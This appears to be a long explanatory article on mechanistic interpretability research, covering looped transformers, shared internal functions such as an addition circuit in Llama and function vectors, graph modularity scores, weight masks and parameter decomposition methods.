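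Baton-Q has a different problem. Its side stream puts the answer to a single-fact sentence in a slot that the final position can read. The network can then copy the answer on the second pass instead of looking it up again. Single-fact sentences are the second pass's only training on group B, so its lookup for those entities gets worse. Hiding the slot raised final accuracy from 29% to 80%.

Zhang and Chen also isolated the effect of the input's form by filling the slots of Baton-Q₀ with the raw internal state instead of an embedding. The state still predicted the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the group B questions, but accuracy on those questions stayed at 3% or less. Accuracy on new questions about group A exceeded 90%, so the network had learned to use raw states only for entities it had practised with.

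The decline in Baton-Q₀ is harder to explain. At the end of training on every token, the model still recalled every fact about group B and usually found the right bridge entity. Writing the correct entity into the slot by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The second lookup had stopped working for these questions, even though the weights held the fact and the input was correct.

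Zhang and Chen suspected that the network was learning accidental word frequencies in its training sentences, so they replaced the observed next words with probabilities that treated all entities alike. Accuracy still declined. With these new targets, it stayed at 99% or more only when the network no longer had to predict any of the words before the answer in two-hop sentences. Why those predictions interfere is unknown. Language models train on every token, so the near-perfect results from training on answers alone may be a poor guide to what these models learn. However, the experiment used small networks and one rigid sentence pattern.

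### Adding facts to a shared store

When a function in a program reads from a table, every later call can use a newly added row. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested whether the same holds for transformers with shared weights. Their networks first learned to combine facts from a set of 40,000. The researchers then trained them on 2,000 new facts and a sample of old ones, without any two-hop questions that used the new facts.

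Networks that had learned to recover the bridge entity could often answer at once when a question needed a new fact first and an old one second. They failed when the second lookup needed the new fact, even though they had found the bridge entity. Combining new facts reliably took either another long period of training or many more examples. A shared store therefore does not by itself let a network use a fact wherever it is needed.

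Training a network to combine each fact with others can replace much of the long training. Originally, networks took about a million steps to handle facts they had not been trained to combine. When He and colleagues added two-hop questions that used each of those facts as both a first and a second hop, training took 300,000 steps and produced the same internal route through the bridge entity. They conclude that long training gradually connects more facts to a route that already exists.

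Extra practice for the second position alone produced networks that only appeared to have learned the route. Their accuracy on new questions rose in the usual delayed way, but their correct answers did not pass through a recognisable bridge entity. These networks could memorise new facts but not combine them with old ones.

### Written reasoning as a loop

A language model can also return a result to its first layer by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. When a standard transformer writes "Alice" before it answers, her name enters the first layer as a token, in the same form as in the sentence "Alice's boss is Mary". The result matches the input format without any special slots, which explains how the networks of Johnston and colleagues could use only one copy of each fact when they wrote out the bridge entity.

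Writing out steps also lets the model vary their number with the question, since it continues until it produces an answer and a marker that ends the text. But each step has to fit into words. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, whereas a looped network passes on thousands of numbers at every position. A loop can keep several candidates for the bridge entity, but writing a name commits the model to one unless it also writes out the alternatives.

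Suppose a question has ten tokens and the model has 20 layers. Looping through all the layers twice takes 10 × 20 × 2 = 400 layer applications. Running them once and writing the single word "Alice" as an extra token takes 11 × 20 = 220, because writing repeats the computation only for the new token, while looping repeats it for the whole question. If the model writes ten tokens before answering, both methods take 400.

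The loop has a shorter delay because a computer can process all ten tokens of the question in parallel, so it runs only 40 layers in sequence. A model that writes ten tokens must run 220 layers in sequence, because it can't begin a new token before it has chosen the previous one. This comparison leaves out the extra computation attention needs as the text grows, but it shows why short written steps can take less computation than loops but more time.

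Loops also use memory. A transformer keeps a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token, and each pass through the loop may need its own cache. Raschka, in *looped depth sharing*, calculates that Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, uses 1.5 mebibytes of cache per token with four passes, or about 15 gigabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens. When generating text, Ouro can keep only the final pass's cache, which cuts the memory to a quarter with little loss in performance. Written reasoning adds to the cache with every word, but doesn't multiply it by a number of passes.

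Loops also increase the computation needed for training. Ma (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, notes that each additional pass also adds computation when the model reads a prompt, generates text or learns by reinforcement. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters came close to a standard model with 3.9 billion on reasoning and reading tests, using the same computation per answer. The looped model took 1.4 times as much computation to train, and its main advantage was that it stored only 37% as many weights.

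### Looped language models in 2026

By late 2026, developers had released looped models in a wide range of sizes. Most repeat only part of the network or use only two passes.

| Model | Parameters | Layers that repeat | Passes | Layer applications per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-Thinking | 2.6 billion | All 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige 4.2 | 3 billion | All 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Dory1.0 | 4 billion | Middle 20 of 36 | 2 | 56 |
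| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | Middle 12 of 24 | 3 | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | Middle 28 of 78 | 2 | 106 |

Looped models still have only basic rules for when to stop. Ouro was trained to estimate after each pass whether to stop, but Raschka found that the released software runs all four passes and only then chooses which result to use. Nanbeige's developers fixed the number of passes at two because more passes helped little and slowed training. Rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also a looped model were unconfirmed in September 2026, when Raschka discussed them in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026).

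GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, began as a standard model. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) reports that simply repeating the middle layers made the activations grow with each pass, so later layers received inputs unlike any they had trained on. This is another mismatch between output and input, but in the scale of the whole residual stream, not in the representation of one entity. Z.ai added gates that control how much each pass writes into the stream.

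Z.ai published a controlled comparison only for a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. The looped version scored 30.4% on a mathematics competition test, against 19.2% for the version without loops, and wrote between 2% and 15% fewer tokens across five tests. Z.ai suggests that some of the reasoning moved from the written text into the loop. Maier finds this plausible but notes that the looped version also received about 10% more training computation.

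Loops have not replaced written reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents looping as a way to reach answers with fewer tokens. But in independent tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Inkling wrote about 152,000 tokens per task, 38% more than Qwen3.8 27B, a model with the same overall score. Inkling still needed 2.8 times less computation because it uses far fewer weights for each token (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026). Because these are two different models, the comparison can't show how many tokens Inkling would write without its loop.

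Looping gives modest gains in better-matched experiments. *Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (2026) trained looped models with 69 and 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Across four benchmarks, they averaged 1.16 and 2.29 percentage points higher than standard models with matched budgets. A survey, *Looped Transformers* (2026), concludes that the benefit depends on which resource is scarce and what one measures.

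These models could score higher without calling stored functions, because an extra pass could refine a representation or carry out a different operation with the same weights. For instance, Z.ai reports that the first pass in GLM-5.4 mainly builds context and the second writes its update in full. Kohli and colleagues mention a 2025 analysis that found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning between passes in Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters.

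Some methods for improving looped models even reduce reuse. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. In *Looping Beyond Twice*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that routers in looped models tend to choose the same experts on every pass, and that the gains from extra passes soon fade or turn into losses. They treat the repeated choice as a fault and give each pass its own router, so that different passes use different experts. This may well improve general performance, but if the fact about Alice's boss is stored in an expert that runs only on the first pass, the model will need another copy of it to answer a question that uses the fact on the second pass.

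## Which parts language models share across tasks

A standard transformer has trouble applying one stored function at two successive depths, but different tasks can use the same function in different forward passes. A question about dates and a plain sum could share one adder, much as two programs can import the same library function. Researchers have found many parts of language models that contribute to several tasks. To count as an internal function, a shared part should meet three conditions:

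- It performs the same operation in each task.
- Swapping its input changes the result in the way that operation predicts.
- Different later parts of the network read its output.

The Python function `leap` meets all three conditions. It always applies the leap-year rule, changing the year from 1900 to 2000 changes the result from False to True, and a calendar and a payroll program can use the result differently.

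Finding the same components at work in two tasks does not show that the tasks share an operation. Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) tested this in *Latent Assembly*, using small transformers built from known programs, such as reversing a list or shifting it by two places. They compared 12 mechanisms in pairs to see whether the two performed the same operation. Comparing how each mechanism transformed its input gave the right answer for all 66 pairs, while measuring overlap between attention heads gave it for only 33.

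### Copying a name or a colour

In an early study of sharing, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the circuits that GPT-2 Medium had learned for two tasks. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform an identifiable computation. In one task, Matthew and Robert are at school, Robert gives a ring to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Matthew". In the other, the prompt lists three coloured objects and the model has to give the colour of one.

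The two circuits contain 32 important heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, such as "Robert" or "pencil", and later "mover" heads copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The steps in between differ. In the name task, three inhibition heads write a signal that steers the mover heads away from Robert. In the colour task, three other heads supply the object the question is about.

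GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues then made the inhibition heads attend to the two wrong colours. They did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from their behaviour in the name task. The researchers needed the right answers to do this, so the result shows how the heads interact, not how well the model could do alone.

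The mover heads therefore perform the same operation in both tasks and respond predictably when the input changes. There is weaker evidence that different later parts of the model read the heads' output, because in both tasks the heads mainly write the answer directly. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. Both of its tasks ended in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads might have been processing the evidence or just producing the answer.

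Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model could not use the inhibition heads properly in the colour task because of their depth. The heads that identify the object are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the information may reach the inhibition heads too late. A looped network could use the inhibition heads on its next pass.

### One adder for numbers, months and hours

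The addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B is a stronger candidate for a part shared across tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* examined how the model answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle and could in principle move six steps around it. It handles weekdays and hours the same way.

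The researchers found the directions in the residual stream, just before the layer 18 MLP, that carry the starting month and the number of months to add. They could then change one input at a time. For example, replacing April with October in a question about two months after April should change the answer from June to December. Swaps like this had the predicted effect more than 95% of the time.

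They also swapped results between tasks. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying the result from the August question into an unrelated sum made it answer "14" or sometimes "114", perhaps because questions about months never require a hundreds digit. Counting both kinds of answer, the swap from months to sums worked more than 60% of the time, and it never made the model name a month. Results of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers after the swap, so the circuit had computed the full sum.

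Even some wrong answers started from a correct sum, which the model then failed to convert to the right month. Among month questions the model got wrong, such as 20 months after October, copying the adder's result into an addition problem revealed the right total 63% of the time.

Most of the addition in layer 18 takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that track the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10. They include all the neurons that the researchers identified for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours.

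This circuit meets the first two conditions. It probably meets the third too, since later layers turn the same sum into a number, a month or an hour, but the researchers did not trace which parts do this. The conversion does not seem to be a general function, because Llama can turn 14 into February but can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 12. The study tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons help find the month four months before July.

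One adder with several converters takes fewer weights than a separate adder for each task, so a preference for short programs would favor this kind of sharing. The model can't reuse the adder for a chain of additions within one forward pass, because it runs the adder at only one depth.

### Counting down to a target length

Attention heads can share an operation too. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (July 2026), Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen described a circuit that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses to track how much text remains before a target length. They asked the model for sentences of a set length that ended in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three heads in layer 18 were active at different stages of the sentence, and their combined output was largest just before the end, whatever the target length.

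The heads in effect take two inputs, the current position and the target length. The query from the current token represents the position, and a key from an earlier token represents the target length. An attention head compares its query with the keys and attends most where they match. Here the match is generally closest when the text is about to reach its target length.

To test whether the target length was an input, the researchers replaced its internal representation with the one from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence. The model then became much more likely to produce the final word at the shorter length. The swap worked in layers up to 18 and had almost no effect in later layers, which fits with the heads in layer 18 using the length.

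The model also uses lengths that it infers. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will have the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters and replaced the activations at the closing marks with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. The heads' keys represent stated and inferred lengths in similar ways, even though length is in words in one prompt and in characters in another.

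The researchers then built detectors from the heads' outputs and ran them on 10,000 text samples and 5,000 chatbot conversations. The detectors responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells, and in haiku and lists of coin tosses. These are selected examples, and of these the researchers intervened only in the DNA-like setting of repeated strings. Direct evidence that the model uses a stored target length therefore covers far fewer tasks than the detectors responded to.

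The operation and the swaps both fit the definition of an internal function. The operation's output also has different effects across tasks, since the model may need to produce "telescope" in one and a quotation mark in another. But the swaps changed the lengths that the heads read, and the main evidence that these three heads do the counting is how their outputs grow as the end approaches. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a similar mechanism to break lines of text, which suggests that different models learn the same solution.

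### Large parts look more shared than small ones

Two tasks can use the same large component but entirely different parts inside it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much this matters in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each question, they scored each part by its contribution to the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of parts kept for at least half of its questions. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual neurons.

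| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of one question's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is disabled instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The large components were consistent from question to question but hardly specific to a task. Disabling one task's circuit hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as disabling the unrelated task's own circuit. Neurons were far more task-specific, but different questions from the same task used mostly different neurons. Another scoring method showed the same difference between large components and neurons.

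In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were whole MLP blocks, and the other three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, whatever the task, and the other two attended to words that mattered for the answer.

Each MLP block in this model contains 8,192 neurons. If two tasks each use 100 neurons in a block, chosen at random, they will share only about one. Counting shared blocks would therefore show that the tasks use the same part, even though they have almost no neurons in common. An MLP block is more like a library than a function, because two tasks may use the same block without sharing any function within it, just as two programs may import the same library without calling any of the same functions.

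Comparing units as small as neurons can also miss a shared function. Some neurons in the addition circuit respond mainly to certain sums, such as even ones. A method that keeps the most important neurons for each question could therefore select different neurons for 18 + 4 and 20 + 7, although the same circuit adds both. So the low consistency of neuron circuits doesn't rule out a general procedure spread across many neurons.

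The result also depends on how researchers score the parts. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. With attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, one scoring method gave an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits for different tasks, while two scoring methods gave an overlap of 0.23 on the same task. Changing the scoring method could therefore change a circuit more than changing the task did.

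These findings weaken any argument based on overlap alone, including the one from the 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium. They weaken the evidence for the addition circuit less, because the researchers identified shared neurons and moved results between tasks. All four of those tasks require a sum, whereas most of Li and Subramani's tasks have no obvious operation in common.

### The same heads responding to different facts

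A shared head can respond to different information in each task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (October 2026), Mohapatra and Bassett gave models three facts about which points in a diagram have arrows between them. One instruction was to check whether the arrow in fact 1 was present, and another was identical except that it referred to fact 2.

The researchers calculated the average difference between early activations under the two instructions. They added this difference while the written instruction still asked about fact 1, and subtracted it when the instruction asked about fact 2. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B switched to the other fact on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers. The share of one later head's response that depended on fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and by 92 points in the equivalent head in Qwen.

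The edit seems to act like a change of argument in a function call, as if n changed from 1 to 2 in a Python function `read(facts, n)` that returns the nth fact. But restoring the head's original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, and most heads in the later layers also switched to the other fact. The function that selects the fact may therefore be earlier in the model and make its result available to all of these heads, so that this head only reads the result.

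The heads' effects on later parts of the model also changed. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, Mohapatra and Bassett compared a question about a direct arrow with one about a path made of two arrows. When the question was about the direct arrow, disturbing an early head affected a later head more than twice as strongly, but affected a later point in the residual stream less. This doesn't rule out a function call, because two callers can use the same returned value in different ways.

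It is harder to tell whether the head itself performs a different computation. Its weights never change, so it always computes the same function of the whole residual stream. The same is true of every part of every network, so calling the computation the same is informative only if a simple operation, stated in advance, predicts what the part will do with new inputs. "Return the requested fact" does this well for the two reading tasks. Nobody has yet identified a similar operation that covers both the path question and the direct-arrow question, so for that pair it is at least as plausible that the same part performs different computations.

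Another experiment gave mixed evidence of sharing. The researchers used a simple formula, fitted to the model's current task, to predict how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one. In Gemma, this formula had 54% less error than an average of the formulas for both tasks. In Qwen, it had only 5% less error, so the averaged formula worked almost as well as the task-specific one.

### Function vectors as names for tasks

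The edit that switched between facts is related to a function vector, a pattern of activations that makes a model perform a particular task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares these patterns to function references, which let one part of a program specify the function that another part should run.

To make a function vector, they gave a model prompts with several examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites. They identified a small set of heads that helped the model recognise the task, averaged each head's output over many prompts, and added the averages together:

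function vector = sum of the chosen heads' average outputs

They then added the vector to the residual stream for a new prompt that contained a word but no examples. GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only words that the models had answered correctly after seeing ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences, including some meant to be completed with a word's meaning.

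The vectors worked best in the early to middle layers, and their effect fell sharply in late layers. A vector that simply contained the answer should still work near the end. The decline suggests that a function vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, which fits the comparison to a function reference.

Programmers can also combine functions, so Todd and colleagues tried arithmetic on the vectors. Given a list of countries, one task was to name the first country's capital, and others were to copy the first or last country. They combined the three vectors to get a new task:

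capital of last = capital of first + copy last − copy first

For the list Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France, the new vector should make GPT-J produce Paris. GPT-J was right 60% of the time with this vector, compared with 32% when given ten examples of the task. The same approach failed at translating the last word into French, where accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% from examples. Only some function vectors combine in this way, whereas a program can apply any suitable function to the last item in a list.

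A name should also stay the same when the format of the question changes. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that two function vectors for the same relation pointed in nearly unrelated directions when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. The vectors also carried over parts of the original format. For the word "salty", a vector from English examples made "sweet" more likely, one from French examples favoured the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice questions favoured an opening bracket.

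Opiełka and colleagues found other heads that represent a relation more consistently across formats. Vectors from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points in all three cases, but they usually had weaker effects than function vectors when the format stayed the same. The two sets of heads hardly overlapped, so the activations that best represent the relation "opposite of" are different from those that most strongly make the model produce opposites.

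A function vector acts as a name in a limited sense, because it selects a task that the model can then apply to new words, but it also specifies some of the output format. A working vector doesn't prove that a single stored function carries out the task, since the vector could change the behaviour of many separate parts of the model at once.

### Passing values between operations

A function call needs an input as well as a name. Chen and colleagues looked for such inputs in prompts that contained a table of people and their details. To answer a question about the first person's job, a model has to select that person's record and then look up the job in it. The researchers copied the internal result of the selection step from one prompt into another. The second prompt had different records and asked for a city.

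When activations were copied from a prompt that selected Alice's record into a second prompt, the model gave Alice's city from the second prompt's table. This happened every time in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and 83% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. The copied activations therefore specified which record to read without carrying the answer, much like an argument that a program passes to a lookup function. The model could also use the same reference to look up other details, such as a job or an age.

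In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested more generally whether several later operations read the same internal state. They saved the state before the prompt revealed whether the model would have to compare, reverse or combine the information in it. They then compared the description length of one summary for all the operations with that of separate summaries for each operation. In both models they studied in detail, the shared summary was shorter and had similar accuracy. However, the method wrongly detected a shared state in one of 12 cases on test networks with known designs. A shared state also resembles a variable more than a function, as does the output of an edge detector.

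Even when operations are reusable, one may not be able to use another's output directly, as is also true of successive passes in some looped networks. Chen and colleagues studied lookup, addition and comparison in separate tasks, then tried to connect them. Copying the raw output of one operation into the input of another never worked. They then fitted a translation for each operation's output and input, without training on any of the connections they later tested. With these translations, the connections worked between 84% and 95% of the time.

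The translated operations could also run in longer chains. One task was to look up a sensor reading, add a correction and compare the total with a threshold. Qwen and Gemma both reached about 81% accuracy with the chained operations, compared with about 33% when they answered directly and 100% when they wrote out their reasoning. The models therefore contain operations that can work together as function calls. But an outside program ran each operation separately and carried the values between them, so the experiment does not show that the models chain these operations within a single forward pass.

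## Whether simplicity produces separable modules

A part of a network that serves many tasks has to connect to the parts that handle each task, which makes it hard to separate from the rest. This complicates a common argument that training for simplicity should produce modules, meaning groups of weights or neurons that each do a distinct job and have few connections to the rest of the network. Modular wiring has a short description, but so do other kinds of wiring, and connecting the groups to each other may shorten the description most.

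### Short descriptions and modular wiring

Short descriptions might favour modules because recording which group each neuron belongs to can shorten the description of a network's connections. *Regular Decomposition* (2017) notes that any graph (a set of nodes joined by connections) can be written in n(n − 1)/2 bits, one for each pair of its n nodes, and that structure in the graph can make the description much shorter. For 1,000 neurons, the full list takes 499,500 bits. Suppose the neurons form ten equal groups, with connections between half of the pairs inside each group but only 1% of the pairs in different groups. A code that uses only the overall share of connected pairs needs about 161,000 bits, while one that also records each neuron's group needs about 89,000.

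That saving comes from the regularity of the pattern, and the pattern doesn't have to be modular. The shorter code gives each pair of groups its own density of connections, and it works whatever those densities are. If neurons connect only to the next layer, the wiring also has a short description, even though every connection runs between groups.

Minimizing description length also favors sharing functions between tasks, which adds connections between groups of neurons. Suppose one task uses a function that takes 10,000 bits to store, and a second task needs the same function. The second task might need 100 connections to reach it. In a network of a million neurons, each connection takes about 20 bits to address, so sharing the function would add about 2,000 bits, while storing a second copy would add 10,000.

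Extreme compression can hide the structure. In Musat's looped networks, the stored program's functions have no neurons of their own, and clustered wiring makes the network larger. Similarly, well-compressed files look random because any visible pattern could be used to compress them further.

### A score for modularity

The standard graph measure of modularity, from Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman, compares the share of connections inside groups with the share that chance would put there:

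Q = Σ [e/m − (d/2m)²], summed over the groups

Here m is the number of connections in the graph, e is the number inside the group, and d is the number of connection ends at the group's nodes. A graph's modularity is the highest Q that any grouping achieves.

Take six nodes, A to F. A, B and C all connect to one another, as do D, E and F, and one more connection joins C to D. The graph has 7 connections and therefore 14 ends. Each trio has 3 connections inside it and 7 of the ends. If the ends paired up at random, about a quarter of all connections would fall inside each trio, so

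Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.36

Putting all six nodes in one group gives a Q of 0.

Suppose B and E are two copies of the same function. Merging them into one node, S, which keeps the connections of both, saves the bits that the second copy took. The graph still has 7 connections, but its best possible Q falls to 0.03, so sharing one function removes nearly all of this small graph's modularity. Q falls because S connects to A, C, D and F, and any grouping that separates the two tasks must separate S from one of them.

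*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from modularity in engineering. An engineer would consider a library function that a hundred programs call a good example of a module, but on a graph of the calls, that function is a hub that belongs to no group.

### Clusters in trained weights

Filan and colleagues used a related score, the normalised cut, which is lower for more modular networks. In the six-node example it is 0.29 before the merger and 0.93 after it. They divided each network's neurons into 12 groups, then compared the score with those of 50 networks made by shuffling the trained weights within each layer. Shuffling moves the weights without changing their sizes, so a difference in score must come from their arrangement. By this score, trained networks were typically more modular than untrained ones, and often more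 modular than their shuffled versions.

This work began with *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which studied small image classifiers after pruning had removed many of their weights. The classifiers were much more modular when training included dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. *Clustering units in neural networks* also found a large effect from dropout, but it grouped neurons that behave alike instead of neurons with strong connections. Weight penalties had a smaller effect. This is evidence against a straightforward link between simplicity and modules, because weight penalties are the part of training that the theorems connect to short programs and small circuits.

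The same study found that grouping neurons by their responses to inputs gave quite different clusters from grouping them by their effects on outputs.

Shlomi Hod, Filan and others later tested whether clusters found from the weights do anything distinctive. They found clusters whose neurons mattered to the network's performance and responded to related features. Clusters can therefore indicate specialised parts, although Béna and Goodman's networks show that they don't always.

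### Looking for modules with weight masks

Weight masks identify subnetworks by their function instead of by how their neurons connect. Csordás and colleagues froze a trained network's weights and gave each one an adjustable probability of being kept. They trained these probabilities to preserve one chosen function while keeping as few weights as possible. The remaining weights form the subnetwork for that function.

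The method tests whether a network uses different weights for different functions and the same weights for the same function. The arithmetic networks only partly separated addition from multiplication, and they learned addition twice instead of reusing the same weights.

Csordás and colleagues found a similar lack of reuse in networks that translated artificial commands into actions. They trained the networks on all combinations of words, then learned a mask using only some of those combinations. The masked networks did badly on the remaining combinations, so the full networks must have relied on weights specific to those combinations instead of one general rule.

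In 2023, Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick used a related pruning method on vision and language models. They often found a subnetwork that handled one part of a task, and could remove it without breaking the other parts. This supports separability, but it doesn't show that the models reuse one subnetwork for the same operation in different places.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, doubt that learned masks find a network's true parts. If a weight is irrelevant to a task, halving it should be as harmless as deleting it, and masks trained only on complete deletion are unlikely to pass that test. However, the finding that the network does not reuse addition does not depend entirely on the masks being right, because deleting the weights for one sum barely affected the network's ability to do the other.

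### Changing goals and costly connections

Two experiments with simulated evolution produced modules by adding pressures beyond getting the right answer. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits while switching between two goals:

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

(x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

Circuits that evolved for one fixed goal were usually not modular. Other circuits evolved while the goal kept switching between two goals that needed the same two XOR results and differed only in how they combined them. XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. These circuits developed separate XOR modules and could adapt to each switch within a few generations, because only the last step had to change.

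Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed in 2013 that modules can evolve even when the goal stays the same. They evolved networks to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of a tiny image. Selecting for both accuracy and few connections produced much more modular networks than selecting for accuracy alone.

A penalty on connections resembles a penalty on description length, since each connection takes bits to write down. But in the image task, the network had to examine both halves in one pass, so it couldn't save connections by using the same detector twice. Where sharing is possible, the same penalty can favour it. For example, if a second caller can reach a function with 1,000 internal connections through 100 connections, sharing the function takes fewer connections than copying it.

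Penalizing long connections more directly discourages sharing between distant parts of a network. In 2023, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark trained networks by gradient descent, giving each neuron a position in space and adding a penalty proportional to the length of each connection. On simple tasks, the networks developed visible modules. A local copy of a function can incur a smaller penalty than a long connection to a shared one, so a network may become more modular by reusing functions less.

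The evolved networks are weaker evidence about ordinary training. Mutation and selection can favour a circuit because it will adapt well to the next goal, whereas gradient descent reduces the error on the current examples. Ordinary training also doesn't penalise the distance between neurons.

### Do groups of topics count as functions?

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, March 2026) groups the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models by the texts that activate them. Its algorithm divides the neurons and texts into modules, each containing a group of neurons and the texts on which those neurons are most active. It scores a division by multiplying the average activation inside modules by a measure of how balanced the module sizes are. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to the module that most improves the score, then does the same for the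 texts, and repeats until nothing moves.

The algorithm scored 56.9 with five modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, while the best standard clustering method scored 34.6. Yu and colleagues also report that their modules capture more meaningful topics and perform better on downstream tasks.

The score shows that the algorithm is good at finding such groups. But the algorithm has to put every neuron in exactly one group, so the score doesn't show that the model consists of separate modules. Yu and colleagues describe this constraint as a simplification that captures each neuron's primary role, and suggest looking for the neuron's other roles afterwards.

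Topics are also different from functions. Llama's addition neurons help with plain sums, months and hours, but a strict division by topic would have to assign each one to either arithmetic or dates. Two neurons that are both active on medical texts may compute unrelated things. A group of neurons active on the same texts could contain an internal function, but shared activity isn't enough to show that it does.

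### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for modules without assuming that they consist of whole neurons, or that each weight belongs to only one of them. It writes a network's weights, θ, as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

A weight of 0.5, for example, could get 0.3 from one component and 0.2 from another. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach and derived three requirements from minimum description length:

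- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little machinery as possible.

They measure machinery by rank, the number of independent directions a matrix of weights can read and write. A rank-one matrix detects one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. A 768 by 3,072 weight matrix contains about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one matrix of that size can be described with only 3,840.

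These requirements reflect the researchers' preference for short descriptions, so finding simple components does not by itself show that training favored them. Researchers must be able to use the components to predict how removing or changing them affects the network.

The 2025 method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the most influential components, runs the network again with only those, and adjusts the components until the output matches the original network's. Braun and colleagues tested it on a network that had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. The network spread each function over several neurons, so no grouping of neurons could separate the functions. APD recovered a component for each of the 100 functions, with some errors.

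APD was impractical beyond toy networks. Each component could be as large as the network itself, and the results depended heavily on a guess about how many components each input needs.

### Random and adversarial removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with rank-one pieces of single matrices. In this method, called SPD, small networks learn to predict how important each piece is to a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies each piece by

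g + (1 − g) × r

where g is the predicted importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays at full strength. One with g = 0.2 can end up anywhere from 20% to full strength. Training adjusts the pieces so that the output survives these random changes, and a penalty keeps g as low as possible.

A decomposition method can report modules that the network does not have. APD did this in the network with 100 functions, where it split the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD found 50 pieces that were all active together for every input, which makes them a single block. The researchers attribute APD's result to a poor guess about the number of active components.

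*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to small transformers, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed a whole language model in 2026. Their method, VPD, adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces. Random removal can miss damaging combinations. For example, removing two pieces with opposite effects might do no harm, even if removing either one alone would.

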